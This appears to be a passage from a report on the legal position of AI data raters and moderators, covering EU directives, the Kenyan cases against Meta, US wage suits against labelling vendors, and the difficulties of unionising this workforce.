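Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian report based on EUobserver's survey. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already had laws that met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Stawiska reports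 in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026) that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing protections.

The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until her country has made it national law. The EU's top court can fine late governments, as it fined Germany €34 million over a whistleblower directive, but the money doesn't go to the workers. Existing law can sometimes help in the meantime. In 2020 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a man who did small jobs through an app, such as photographing shop displays, was an employee.

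### Duties that follow the supply chain

The EU's due diligence directive could do more for the Kenyan employee, because it applies to the buyer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires large companies to look for and address human rights harms among their business partners. These include partners that help develop a product or service, which describes a labelling vendor well. The requirement applies even if the vendor is outside Europe and its workers are not employees.

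The EU narrowed the directive in February 2026. It now applies to:

- European companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover
- companies from elsewhere with over €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU

A company must pass the relevant threshold two years running, and a parent company can pass it based on its whole group's figures. The largest technology companies easily sell enough in the EU to qualify. A smaller American developer with worldwide revenue of €6 billion would be covered only if more than a quarter of that revenue came from the EU. Its maximum fine would then be 3% of worldwide revenue, or €180 million.

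Countries have until 26 July 2028 to pass the necessary laws, and companies must start complying a year later, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026). The amendments also weakened companies' duties. The law firm Clifford Chance says in *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026) that companies should ask partners with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only as a last resort. Many labelling vendors are smaller than that, and a developer that doesn't ask for their time records is unlikely to detect unpaid work.

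Companies also no longer have to end a business relationship as a last resort when they can't stop the harm. This might sometimes help workers, who could lose their jobs if the contract ended. But it removes a threat that developers could have used to make a vendor improve.

Another change removed the EU-wide rules on when victims can sue, leaving this to each country, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *Omnibus I Directive published*. A worker who wins under national law must receive full compensation, and courts must be able to order the company to disclose evidence. Such disclosure could help a rater who has never seen the contract between her employer and the developer. She or her union could also report a company to a European regulator without going to court, and ask the regulator to protect her identity.

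| | Self-employed rater on a platform | Outsourcing firm's employee | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO Convention 193 | Covers her if the country where she works ratifies it | Doubtful | Not in force |
| Platform Work Directive | Covers her if she works in the EU | Doubtful in the EU; doesn't apply in Kenya | Four countries met the deadline |
| Due diligence directive | Protects her through a large enough buyer | The same | Applies from July 2029 |

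### The Kenyan cases against Meta

The Kenyan cases test whether workers can hold a client responsible under ordinary employment law. Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama in 2022, alleging exploitation and poor mental health support. Sama had dismissed him after he tried to form a union, according to People of Color in Tech (2024).

In March 2023 about 185 other Facebook moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the company that took over the moderation contract. They alleged that Sama had dismissed them for trying to organise and that Majorel had then refused to consider them for the same jobs. They also want compensation for low pay and damage to their mental health. AP reported that they are seeking $1.6 billion, about $8.6 million each.

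Meta argued in both cases that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it had no operations in the country and did not employ the moderators directly, according to Jacaranda FM's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings*. The labour court disagreed, let the moderators serve court papers on Meta in the United States, and temporarily blocked the dismissals. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal upheld the decision that Meta could face trial. NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts* reported that the judges found the labour court could properly intervene when the moderators were at risk of losing their jobs.

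This ruling is an important win for outsourced workers, but it settles only where they can sue. The court did not find that Meta was their employer for every purpose, or that anyone dismissed or blacklisted them unlawfully. A trial court would still have to weigh the medical reports on their trauma.

Settlement talks between the moderators and Meta collapsed in October 2023, according to MyJoyOnline. Capital News' *Kenya* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the labour court postponed a ruling in two cases against Meta, which delayed the trial. Tech-ish reported another postponement in April, three years after the larger group sued. Sama's liquidation makes the claim against Meta more important, since a judgment against a company with no money left may be worth very little.

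Some Kenyan politicians want to close this route. In 2024, Senator Aaron Cheruiyot introduced the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill to make outsourcing companies, rather than their foreign clients, responsible for workers' employment claims. President William Ruto backed the idea as a way to attract outsourcing jobs. Clients might well prefer a country where they face less legal risk, but such a law could leave workers with nobody to sue if their employer closed.

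It could also conflict with Convention 193 if Kenya ratified it. The Convention lets governments decide how to divide duties between platforms and intermediaries, but the division must ensure that someone fulfils them. Making an insolvent vendor solely responsible for unpaid wages would not meet that requirement.

### Wage and privacy claims against vendors

In the United States, most disputes about raters' pay depend on whether the raters are employees. Former contractors for Scale AI's Outlier platform sued the company in California in December 2024 and January 2025, alleging misclassification and underpayment. Others alleged psychological harm from tasks involving violence and abuse. In May 2025 a contractor made a similar misclassification claim against Surge AI, which runs the platform DataAnnotation.

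California's employment test favours workers. It treats someone as an employee unless the company proves that she is free from its control, that her work falls outside its usual business, and that she has an independent business. A labelling vendor would probably struggle to prove the second condition, because it sells labelling. It could argue that it only runs a marketplace where raters find clients, but this is hard to defend if it also trains the raters, checks their answers and sets their pay.

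The outcome can make a large difference to a rater's pay. Suppose a rater gets $20 an hour for 29 hours a week and spends another eight hours on unpaid waiting and training that would count as working time. Federal law averages her pay over the week, so her $580 for 37 hours comes to $15.68 an hour, well above the federal minimum of $7.25. California requires at least the minimum wage for each hour worked. At the 2025 rate of $16.50, an employee would be owed another $132 a week for the eight unpaid hours, while a genuine contractor would be owed nothing for them.

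Courts and regulators often make no finding on allegations like these, because companies usually settle without admitting fault. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle American moderators' claims of psychological harm, and no court ruled on whether it had broken the law. The US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale AI's pay practices in 2025, but that doesn't establish that the company had complied with the law.

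European privacy law offers another route. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a campaign group based in Vienna, filed five privacy complaints against Scale AI. The complaints are at an early stage and their allegations are unproven. Data protection authorities can order companies to release or delete personal data, and can fine companies up to 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

Privacy law is especially useful to raters because it protects people whether or not they are employees, and it can cover automated decisions that cost people their income. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million over automated systems that removed drivers, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. A rater suspended by software is in a similar position, though a regulator would have to examine how much the software decided by itself.

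### What organising has achieved

The clearest gain in pay was the raise of $4.50 an hour won by Appen's American raters, worth nearly $6,800 a year to someone paid for 29 hours a week. Google later ended its contract with Appen, and the raters had no agreement with Google that would have preserved their jobs or their new rate.

Some of those raters belonged to the Alphabet Workers Union. The union can publicise complaints and support members, but Google and its vendors don't have to negotiate with it unless a group of workers wins formal recognition. It has since organised raters at GlobalLogic. Many workers there blamed the 2025 job losses on their complaints about pay, and two filed unfair dismissal claims with the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces American union law. Those claims don't by themselves establish that GlobalLogic retaliated.

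Even workers who win formal recognition may not get to bargain. In 2023 contractors who worked on YouTube Music through the vendor Cognizant voted unanimously to join the union. The labour board decided that Google was their joint employer and had to bargain with them, but Google refused and appealed. The contract with Cognizant ended before the appeal court ruled. In 2025 the court dismissed the dispute as moot, because there was no longer a group of workers for Google to bargain with.

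In Kenya, moderators and data workers for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in May 2023 to form the African Content Moderators Union. The Data Labelers Association followed in early 2025 and has helped produce pay figures that vendors don't publish, which labellers can use when they ask for higher pay. Neither group has yet won anything as large as the pay rise at Appen, but James Oyange had a practical success when he used European privacy law to obtain moderators' contracts. Data Workers United launched in late 2026 and is too new to have much of a record.

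### Why it is hard to organise raters

Confidentiality clauses leave raters unsure what they can tell each other. American employees have a legal right to discuss their pay with colleagues, whatever their contracts say, but independent contractors don't have the same protection. Contractors who agree on a minimum rate may even risk breaking competition law, which treats them as separate businesses fixing a price.

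Raters who work from home may never meet, and the vendor often runs the only chat channel they share, which it can read or close. A union also has trouble proving majority support if nobody outside the company knows how many raters there are. Kenyan employers must recognise a union that represents a simple majority of the employees it could cover, but this doesn't help self-employed raters, who have no employer.

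The Platform Work Directive deals with some of these problems. Platforms must give workers a way to contact each other privately and must not monitor those conversations. They must tell workers' representatives how many people work through them and, on request, the average hours and income of regular workers. They must not punish people for using their rights under the directive, or process personal data to predict who might join a union. These rules could significantly help raters in Europe once national laws put them into effect.

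They don't stop a developer from moving its work to another vendor, which is probably the hardest problem. A union that wins higher pay at one vendor makes that vendor more expensive than its rivals. Garment workers faced a similar problem because clothing brands could switch factories. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 brands signed a legally binding agreement with unions on safety at the brands' suppliers there.

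A similar agreement with AI developers could set pay and exposure limits for every vendor they used, so developers couldn't avoid them by switching vendors. But the brands signed after a disaster that customers had seen on television. Most raters work out of public view, and many don't know which developer they would need to pressure.
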